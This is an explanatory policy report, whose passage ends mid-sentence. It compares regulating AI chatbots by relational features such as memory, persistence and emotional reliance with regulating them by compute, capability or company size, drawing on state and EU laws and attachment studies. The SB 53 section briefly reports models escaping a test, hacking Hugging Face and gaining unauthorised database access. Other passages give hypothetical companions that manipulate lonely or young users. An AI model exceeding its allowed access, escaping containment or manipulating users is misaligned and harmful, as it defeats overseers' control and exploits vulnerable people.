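# Regulating AI systems by the relationships they form rather than by their capabilities

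## What does it mean to regulate an AI system by the relationships it forms?

Regulating an AI system by the relationships it forms means attaching legal duties to features of its continuing contact with a user, such as whether it carries information from one conversation into the next, whether the same person keeps coming back, and whether that person relies on it for comfort. Several US states have passed laws of this kind since 2025, mostly aimed at companion chatbots. An older group of AI rules applies when a developer trains a model with a very large amount of computation or when a model shows certain abilities. The two groups cover different systems. A small model in a romance app may fall under a companion law despite being far below any computation threshold, while a very powerful model used only inside a laboratory may exceed the threshold but have no public users.

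A user can have a "relationship" with an AI system in this sense whether or not the system has feelings. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) reports from psychological research that users typically know they are talking to software and can become attached anyway. The legal scholar Clare Huntington therefore argues that regulation must start from how users experience these products, according to a summary of Huntington's work in The Regulatory Review, *Regulating AI Companions* (2026). Huntington takes family law as a precedent, since it already allows intervention in human relationships to deal with abuse, neglect and imbalances of power. The precedent is only partial, because family law mostly concerns people dealing with one another, whereas a company controls the chatbot and can change its personality overnight.

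### Triggers and thresholds

A trigger is the fact about a system, company or use that brings a legal duty into force. Legislators choose the trigger and the duty separately. If the trigger is that a chatbot stores information between sessions, they could require anything from a one-line notice to a yearly outside audit. They could also make company size the trigger for the same notice or audit.

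Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, separate the trigger, which determines whom a law covers, from the duties it imposes. They argue that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as companies, and their sample statute covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They deliberately leave open what those developers would have to do. A law needs both parts to be right, since it could impose a sensible duty on the wrong companies or a useless duty on the right ones.

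Many triggers are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in 2024, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. Regulators compare some quantity with a fixed value and apply more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. For example, US banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision. In AI policy the quantity has mostly been training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

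Every threshold is an imperfect proxy. Most risks rise gradually, but a threshold applies at a single point, and a bank with $249 billion in assets is hardly safer than one with $250 billion. Legislators also have to choose something measurable, such as a bank's assets, even if what they fear is much harder to measure, such as the damage its collapse would do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law uses proxies all the time and object only to poor ones. An argument against using memory or repeated use as a relational trigger therefore has to show that it is a poor proxy for harm, not merely that it is a proxy.

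Bommasani and colleagues sort possible AI thresholds by whether they measure the developer (such as its head count), the cost of the model, the model's test results, or its impact (such as its number of commercial users). Relational triggers are closest to impact thresholds, because they depend on what happens when people use the product. But impact thresholds normally count total users, and a relationship can exist with just one. By that count, a service with 5,000 users is tiny even if each of them talks to it every night.

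Existing frameworks barely cover this kind of risk. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) examined seven AI governance instruments and found that the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, has no category for emotional dependence. A prominent 2023 proposal for regulating frontier models concentrated on catastrophic misuse. The gap is partly due to a difference in purpose, since the frontier proposals were not meant to address loneliness or attachment.

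### Four features of a relationship

Relational triggers draw on four features: persistence, memory, emotional reliance and repeat interaction. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of virtual characters and AI companions, whose habits illustrate how each feature appears in everyday life. The sample is far too small to show how common these habits are.

Persistence means the system presents itself as the same counterpart over time, with a stable name, manner or role. One interviewee had used a single bookkeeping app, whose persona users can configure, for several years.

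An AI system has memory, or persistent memory, when it uses information from earlier sessions in later ones. One interviewee, for example, was pleased when an AI companion asked whether the latest batch of jasmine had dried yet.

Emotional reliance is how much a user turns to an AI for emotional support. One interviewee, for example, vented to the Chinese assistants Doubao and DeepSeek and asked them for advice about other people. Reliance becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy.

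Repeat interaction is simply the same person coming back. One interviewee held about five role-play sessions a week, of 30 to 60 minutes each.

These features differ in who can observe them and when. A company decides on memory and persona before it releases a product. Repeat interaction appears in the usage logs within weeks. The company can only infer emotional reliance from what users write and do. Bommasani and colleagues call the moment when a quantity first becomes measurable its determination time, and they warn that a duty cannot easily apply before then. Legislators could therefore require testing before release for any chatbot with memory, but they could hardly make that requirement depend on whether users have come to rely on the chatbot emotionally.

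The features can also occur separately in practice. A shop's service bot may hold years of order history without anyone feeling attached to it, and someone in distress may rely heavily on a chatbot in a single evening even if it stores no memory. Berrick and Gray (2025), in *Concepts in AI Governance*, make a related distinction between personalization, which means adapting to one user's history and preferences, and personality, which means human-like traits such as warmth or humour. They argue that personality can lead to over-reliance and emotional dependency even in a system without memory. If they are right, a trigger based on memory alone would miss some of the harm.

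### How a chatbot's memory works

A language model does not ordinarily retain anything from a conversation. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use it. Each reply depends on those weights and on the context, the text the model is processing at that moment. A new session starts without the earlier conversation in its context.

Memory is software around the model. During or after a conversation, the system stores facts or a summary with the user's account. In a later session, it adds some of that text to the context along with the user's new message. If a user mentions in March that they are vegetarian and asks for dinner ideas in May, the system supplies the note from March and the model suggests meals without meat, even though its weights have not changed.

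Providers do this in different ways. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes an older version of Claude's memory that refreshed a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours and added it to each new standalone conversation. The current version saves separate topics as the user chats. Claude can also search old conversations and bring relevant passages into the current one.

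ChatGPT's memory now relies less on explicit requests. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, says the feature began in April 2024 with saved notes that depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that composes memories from past chats. The 2026 version also revises them as time passes, so a trip planned for July becomes one that took place in July. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

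The information in these stores can be quite personal. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 memory entries in data donated by 80 ChatGPT users. They found an explicit user request behind only 4% of the entries; the system had created the other 96% without one. About 52% held psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests that were worded differently. Their psychological category is broad, including goals, plans and preferences as well as emotions. The participants were also regular users, with at least 100 conversations each. Still, ChatGPT is a general product, and it gathered this material during ordinary use.

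### Companion apps and general assistants

Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are sold for friendship, romance or emotional support. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are chatbots for many purposes.

Companion chatbots use much the same underlying technology as other chatbots. Fraser and colleagues describe how developers of companion chatbots start from a large language model, retrain it, and write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that gives the chatbot a stable persona. These products typically express affection and remember personal details, and some message the user unprompted. Another company could build a tax helper from the same starting model by writing different instructions.

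Users do some of this themselves. One person Guo and colleagues interviewed used DeepSeek to write long romances with invented characters, while another used DeepSeek and Doubao for venting and ordinary tasks. A single ChatGPT account can also work in both ways. A regular chat may draw on months of history, but the user can open a temporary chat that neither uses old memories nor creates new ones.

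A relationship therefore belongs to a deployment and a user, and cannot be identified by examining a model's weights. The deployment is the whole product as the user meets it, including the instructions, the memory and the interface. Training compute, by contrast, stays the same wherever the model runs. The companion laws reflect this difference. Andrew Eichen, an attorney writing for the privacy association IAPP in 2026, notes that the state chatbot laws all place responsibility on the operator that offers the bot to the public, whichever model it uses. A start-up that rents a model from a large laboratory can owe duties for its companion app that the laboratory does not owe for the model.

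The boundary between the two kinds of product is also getting harder to draw. Berrick and Gray found that providers of general assistants were adding personalization and personality, such as ChatGPT's lifelike voices and Meta's 28 characters. According to research reviewed by Fraser and colleagues, people often begin with a practical task and only later come to value the companionship. A user's original reason for using a product is therefore a poor guide to what it means to them a year later.

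### From ELIZA to the first companion laws

People responded socially to chatbots long before chatbots were capable. In 1966, MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in the user's sentences and turning them into replies. Many users credited it with understanding, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. ELIZA was negligible by any measure of model power, which suggests that attachment need not depend on greater capability.

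Later researchers deliberately designed systems to form relationships with people. Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard (2005) defined relational agents as computer systems designed for long-term social and emotional relationships with their users. Bickmore's Relational Agents Group treats a relationship as something that persists across many interactions, so it designs its agents to store the history they share with a user. Guo and colleagues recount a month-long study in which Bickmore and Picard found that relationship-building behaviour could affect how much people liked and trusted an agent and whether they wanted to keep interacting with it. Microsoft later applied similar ideas in XiaoIce, a social chatbot that its developers optimised for sustained engagement. Replika followed in 2017 and Character.AI in 2022, and large language models made such products far more fluent.

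The EU's AI Act had treated companion chatbots as low-risk systems and imposed little more than transparency duties on them. Fraser and colleagues compare the enforceable rules that Australia, New York and California introduced between August and November 2025, after several deaths had drawn public attention. Australia's code covers harmful content, while the New York and California laws apply specifically to companion chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) identifies 2025 as the first year in which multiple US states introduced or enacted bills explicitly about chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* describes at least three criteria that legislators were using by 2026 to define the systems they were targeting: what a system is capable of, how it behaves or what its maker intended.

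### Criteria for comparing the triggers

Relational triggers and triggers based on compute or capability are both proxies, and legislators can use them side by side. Five criteria allow a comparison:

- Fit to the harm: how closely the trigger follows what legislators want to prevent. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this as the starting point for any threshold.
- Coverage: which products the trigger reaches, including harmless ones that nobody meant to regulate, and which risky ones it leaves out.
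- Resistance to evasion: how much a company would have to change to escape the duty. A trigger is weak if new advertising copy is enough.
- Measurability: whether a company and an outsider would reach the same answer, and how early. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that left companies to decide for themselves whether it covered them, with widespread "null compliance" as the result: companies disclosed nothing, and outsiders could not tell whether they were breaking the rule or exempt from it.
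- Cost to legitimate use: what users lose when the trigger catches a product that does them good. A tutoring program that stores a pupil's progress uses much the same kind of memory as a romantic companion.

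## How do compute, capability and size triggers work, and what do they miss?

The triggers in the main laws on advanced AI do not depend on the user. They depend on what a company did before anyone used its product, usually how much computation it used to train a model. Regulators can check that number, but almost every companion app falls outside these laws.

### Compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York

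Compute thresholds are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one addition or multiplication. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California and New York set theirs ten times higher.

| Rule | Trigger | Harms it targets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | In force since August 2025 |
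| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties if the developer and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue the year before | A single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As amended, close to California's | Similar catastrophic harms | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
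| US Executive Order 14110 | Reporting above 10^26 operations | Mainly national security risks | Revoked |

A model that passes the EU threshold is only presumed to belong in the regulated tier. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model has passed or will pass the threshold, but may argue that the model lacks the "high-impact capabilities" that define the tier. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and its criteria include the number of registered users. Providers in the tier must test their models adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models against theft. The EU's code of practice for these providers lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is closest to the concerns of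 the companion laws, but the code mainly covers manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning. According to the National Law Review's summary, every developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report and tell the state about safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular risk assessments.

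The revenue test was added later. In a July 2025 analysis, California Assembly committee staff explained that a $100 million test would avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September, according to a second Assembly analysis, legislators had raised the figure and dropped mandatory audits to meet opponents' concerns. They also knew that the compute threshold might miss something. The findings in California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) include a warning that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation, but the warning does not mention emotional harm from small models.

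New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that included a test of $100 million in compute costs alongside the 10^26 threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Illinois has enacted a frontier law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. State politics probably allowed little more than this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the more demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

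### A small model on the same scale

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which gives 2 operations. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which gives the other 4.

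Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the figures Meta gave for its Llama 3 8B model in 2024:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 14 times below the EU line and 139 times below California's.

A model of this size can run a popular companion app. Chai Research, which operates one, reported in January 2024 that a blend of three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters each could match or beat a much larger OpenAI model at keeping users engaged and returning. The company tested this on its own users over 30 days. It had a commercial interest in the result because small models are cheaper to run, but engagement and return visits are what a companion company would want to measure.

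A start-up could download the 8-billion-parameter model and fine-tune it on romantic dialogue without coming near a threshold. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough mark of a general-purpose model, so the original developer would have basic documentation duties for it. The start-up would take on provider duties only if its fine-tuning used more than a third of the original training compute, here 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is far more than it takes to create a persona.

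Lowering the threshold would not solve this. A threshold of 7 × 10^23 would also cover translation and coding models of the same size, but it would still miss a companion with 3 billion parameters and the same training data, which would come to 2.7 × 10^23.

### The case for compute triggers

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the most suitable metric currently available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it, for example against records of chip use. Heim and Koessler would use a compute trigger only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, and the results would determine which safeguards they need.

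The timing of these triggers also suits the harms they target. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen is dangerous from the day of its release, even to people who have never used it. A trigger based on returning users would apply far too late, and one based on memory would be irrelevant, since a single conversation might be enough to provide that guidance.

These harms have become less hypothetical. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a review of SB 53 after its first year, describes models that found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. In one 2026 case, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI then asked for a stronger version of SB 53, which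 it had opposed. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law had not covered the incident.

California may now go further. In November 2026 the governor's office published recommendations for baseline standards on all AI companies, independent testing from training through deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Governor of California, 2026). These are still proposals, and Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California law does not yet set any safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

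### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

A fixed compute threshold works only if the most capable models keep exceeding it, and figures from Anthropic put this in doubt. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026). He attributes this to algorithmic progress, meaning training methods that get more capability out of each operation.

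*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. That matters in California because SB 53 counts those stages too. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, notes that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more.

The legal effect depends on what else the company has trained. Under SB 53, a developer becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train one model above the 10^26 threshold. It then has company-level duties, but the transparency report requirement covers only new frontier models, so models below the threshold are exempt. A rival that matched Anthropic's efficient models and never trained anything larger would have no duties under SB 53. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers many of these models, but Anthropic has not published the exact figures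 needed to confirm this.

The gap will probably widen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two, which is below the EU threshold as well.

Meanwhile, more models cross the same compute thresholds as companies buy more hardware. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Those numbers may be too high, since Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, and the same may be true of estimates for other companies' models. A fixed threshold can catch a growing number of ordinary models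 while missing a few very efficient ones that are more dangerous.

Legislators could change the thresholds. The Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new act of parliament, and a California agency must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. Kumar and Manning considered a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep the workload manageable, but it would also exempt older models as training runs grew, even if those models were no safer than before.

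Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, can also miss differences in capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories use it to set shared limits. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Kaplan's counterexample, in which three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index because of later training.

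### Why inference compute escapes

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference, which is the running of a model after it has been trained.

Triggers based on training compute leave a large gap, because a model can become more capable without any more training. It can reason for longer, or produce many candidate answers and choose the best. Ansari gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but might need only 10^24 in a model that uses repeated sampling and longer reasoning. A developer can also turn a modest model into a powerful agent by giving it tools and persistent memory, neither of which adds to its training compute.

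Counting inference compute would help with catastrophic misuse, but it would do little for companion apps, because even heavy use by one person takes very little compute. Generating one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 1.6 × 10^10. If it wrote 2,000 tokens to one user every night for a year, it would generate 730,000 tokens using roughly 1.2 × 10^16 operations, about one sixty-millionth of its training compute. Reading the user's messages and stored memories would add to this, but even a hundredfold increase would bring the total to only about one six-hundred-thousandth.

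### Capability thresholds

Capability triggers depend instead on what a model can do, and AI companies already apply them to themselves through their safety frameworks. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create a known biological threat, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. The framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk, but each company chooses its own.

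A capability trigger fits the harm better than a compute trigger does, and algorithmic progress does not weaken it, since a small model that reaches the threshold is covered just as a large one is. But capability is hard to measure consistently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that standard evaluations cap how much compute an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes both the agent's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Two careful testers with different compute limits could therefore place the same model on opposite sides of a threshold.

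Company frameworks also differ on whether to track a model's influence over people. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in the April 2025 version of its framework. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own in September 2025, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. A companion app that keeps a teenager talking until three in the morning would fall far below that threshold.

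Some analysts call a companion law "capability-based" when it applies to systems that can sustain a relationship. The term can cause confusion because this is a test of relational capacity, which a weak model can meet.

### Triggers based on the company, its users or its content

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to set the threshold at $1 billion of annual spending on AI research and development looks stronger after Kaplan's disclosure. A company may be able to train an excellent model with fewer than 10^26 operations, but the research that makes this possible is expensive and appears in its accounts. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that a company's total spending will remain informative even when the compute used for one model is not.

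Bommasani and colleagues were more sceptical of generic size tests such as head count, which can miss a small firm with a powerful model and burden a large firm that does little with AI. A test based on AI spending avoids burdening the large firm but can still miss the small one.

Company size is the wrong measure for regulating companion apps. A start-up with $30 million in revenue is far below both California's $500 million test and the $1 billion proposal. OpenAI is far above both, but its duties under SB 53 concern catastrophic risk. If a legislature attached duties about emotional reliance to the same size test, they would cover ChatGPT but miss most of the apps sold as companions.

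User counts are more closely tied to everyday harm, because they are a fair guide to how many people a bad update could hurt. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes stricter duties on platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In the US, two state bills from 2026, Utah's HB 286 and Nebraska's LB 1083, include monthly users among the criteria for which chatbot providers they would cover. A company can usually get the number from its logs, though it has to decide how to count people without accounts and people with several.

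The number of users is a poor measure of how deeply a product affects any of them. A size trigger also leaves a new app outside the law until it has grown, and by then its earliest users may have been attached to it for a year.

Australia's trigger is the content a chatbot can produce. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, registered industry codes in September 2025, and they took effect in March 2026. Broadly, a service whose chatbot can produce material such as pornography or encouragement of self-harm must assess that risk and, where the risk is high enough, keep children away from the material, including by checking ages. The trigger doesn't depend on the model's size or the company's revenue, so the rules cover small companion apps as well as large ones.

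This trigger suits one serious kind of harm, and outsiders can check whether it applies by prompting the chatbot. But it misses a companion that produces nothing explicit but still discourages a 15-year-old from seeing friends. It can also cover an image generator that nobody has a relationship with. A company could leave the stricter tier by filtering its outputs well, which is mostly what the regulator wants, and keep every feature that encourages attachment.

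### Where the EU Act places companion apps

The EU AI Act covers companion apps through provisions that don't depend on compute. If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50 requires its provider to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. This requirement applies to a two-person start-up as well as to Google. Users of companion apps usually know they are talking to software, so the notice probably changes little for them.

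Article 5 is much stronger, because it bans certain practices outright. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour. Another covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. To apply either ban to a companion that pleaded with a lonely pensioner not to cancel a subscription, a regulator would have to show that the system materially distorted the pensioner's behaviour, and that it caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The manipulation ban also requires that the technique appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. These conditions are hard to meet when dependence builds gradually over months of pleasant conversation.

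A high-risk category between the ban and the notice carries detailed duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. It lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, but not companionship.

### The Senate draft and federal override

A US federal law could affect both the frontier laws and the companion laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a draft that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026. The draft would give developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might gain the power to request proof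 that developers were taking reasonable steps.

The bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, but the negotiators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether it would identify those models by compute, test results or something else. It would also override state AI laws. If that override were broad, a bill about biological and nuclear threats could remove state duties on companion chatbots without replacing them.

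There are some signs that a federal override of state AI laws would be narrower. President Trump's December 2025 executive order called for a legislative proposal to override those laws but told its drafters to exempt child-safety laws. That exemption would probably save rules for minors but leave provisions that protect adults more exposed. A separate House draft from June 2026 would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

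The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar had not agreed on a bill, and that Cruz expected any committee vote to wait for the session between the November election and the new Congress in January. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The state laws remain in place while Congress negotiates.

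## What evidence ties harm to the relationship rather than to the model's power?

The companion laws rest on the claim that a chatbot becomes more dangerous to its user as conversations grow longer and more intimate and as they replace contact with other people, whether or not the underlying model is powerful. This requires that features such as warmth and repeated contact make people attached, and that the attachment then harms them. Experiments provide good evidence that warmth leads to attachment. The evidence that attachment causes harm is weaker, because most of it shows that heavy users are worse off without showing that the chatbot is the cause.

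### How common emotional use is

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether the loneliness or the use came first. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone in the other 7% used an AI companion, most users of AI companions would still have such a friendship.

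Much of the use of AI for companionship and emotional support happens on general assistants. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, taken before an experiment. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did so daily. Of these users, 68% had used general products such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used products designed for companionship.

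Andrew McStay and Vian Bakir found a similar pattern in November 2025 among 1,009 UK teenagers who used AI companions. ChatGPT was used by 78% of them, and only about 5% gave romance or sex as a reason for using AI companions. According to Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026), 52% had confided in an AI about something important or serious at least once, while 44% would never choose an AI over a real person for a serious matter. The survey covered only users, so its percentages do not describe UK teenagers in general.

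Users are often ambivalent about these relationships. In a June 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), many people with AI companions said their bot gave them comfort, confidence and good advice. But more than a third thought it agreed with them too much, and a majority expected AI to deepen isolation and loneliness.

### A trial that varied warmth and memory

Surveys cannot show what a chatbot does to people, because users choose their own chatbots. Kirk and colleagues removed that choice. They made five versions of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, by adjusting its internal calculations while it generated text. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

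The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 adults to one version of the model. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or UK politics, and whether the model had access to their earlier chats. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

Warmth increased attachment. On 100-point scales, people who used the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people who used the cold ones. They also felt about 10 points better understood and were 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Meanwhile, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

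The researchers looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that can be an early sign of dependence. About 23% of participants showed it. They would expect one additional person to develop the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when warmth was combined with personal topics.

Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting and fell at the warmest. On the researchers' scale, 0 is the unmodified model and 0.5 is the setting with the strongest effects. They placed the typical 2025 model at 0.28, which is already fairly close to that peak.

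Memory had much less effect, which is a problem for laws that use it as a trigger. Participants clearly noticed when the model could see earlier chats, but this made no detectable difference on most measures. It made the AI seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. Participants also thought the warm versions knew them better, even when those versions had no memory. Memory might still matter more over several years, when a user has built up a history that no other product holds, but four weeks of short conversations could not test that.

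Users became more attached and got no lasting benefit from it, but the trial also found no sign that attachment had damaged their health by the end of the month. Warmth had no detectable effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, or on one of loneliness and social connection. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a separate group who used the AI only once suggests that this gap arose because the political conversations helped, not because the personal ones did harm.

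### Time spent with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, this time with ChatGPT, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They randomly assigned participants to nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three options for conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever the participant liked). Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

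People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, socialised less and scored higher for emotional dependence and compulsive use. This result best fits the case for relational triggers, but the researchers did not assign how much time people spent, so someone having a bad month may have talked to ChatGPT more because of it. People's loneliness at the start also predicted their loneliness at the end much better than their time spent chatting did.

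On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both changes.

The conditions the researchers did assign give only mixed support to the idea that intimacy is the problem. Among people who used the chatbot for similar amounts of time, those given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent. Both voices led to less loneliness and dependence than text, though these advantages faded with heavy use. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations, the sort people have with a general assistant, were associated with greater dependence.

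These comparisons are flawed because they adjust for usage time. People talked to the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and used text for 4.4, so the voice itself probably lengthened their conversations, and the adjustment removed part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found that personal topics raised reliance by nearly 9 points compared with politics. Their measure of reliance included acting on the AI's advice, which people are more likely to do about a quarrel with a sister than about tax policy. It is therefore unclear from the two trials whether intimate conversation is riskier in itself.

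The companion analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), suggests that strong emotional use is concentrated in a small group. The researchers collected 4,076 survey responses and ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to detect signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. They looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even in this group, most people rarely or never set off most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, emotional use stayed level or fell for most users but rose for a small group.

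The trial showed a similar concentration, with the heaviest users clearly socialising less and becoming more dependent. OpenAI employees co-wrote both papers, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the conversations are private. If the pattern is right, a trigger that covers every chatbot with memory would impose duties for all users to protect a few of them.

### Studies lasting a year

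In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Those who had used the chatbot most intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship a year later and to share personal information with it. This supports the idea that relationships deepen with repeated use.

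The evidence on well-being is less direct. Heavy use at the start did not by itself predict lower well-being a year later. Instead, people who were heavy users at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers estimated this path by multiplying the two links. For intensity of use they were about −0.17 and 0.14:

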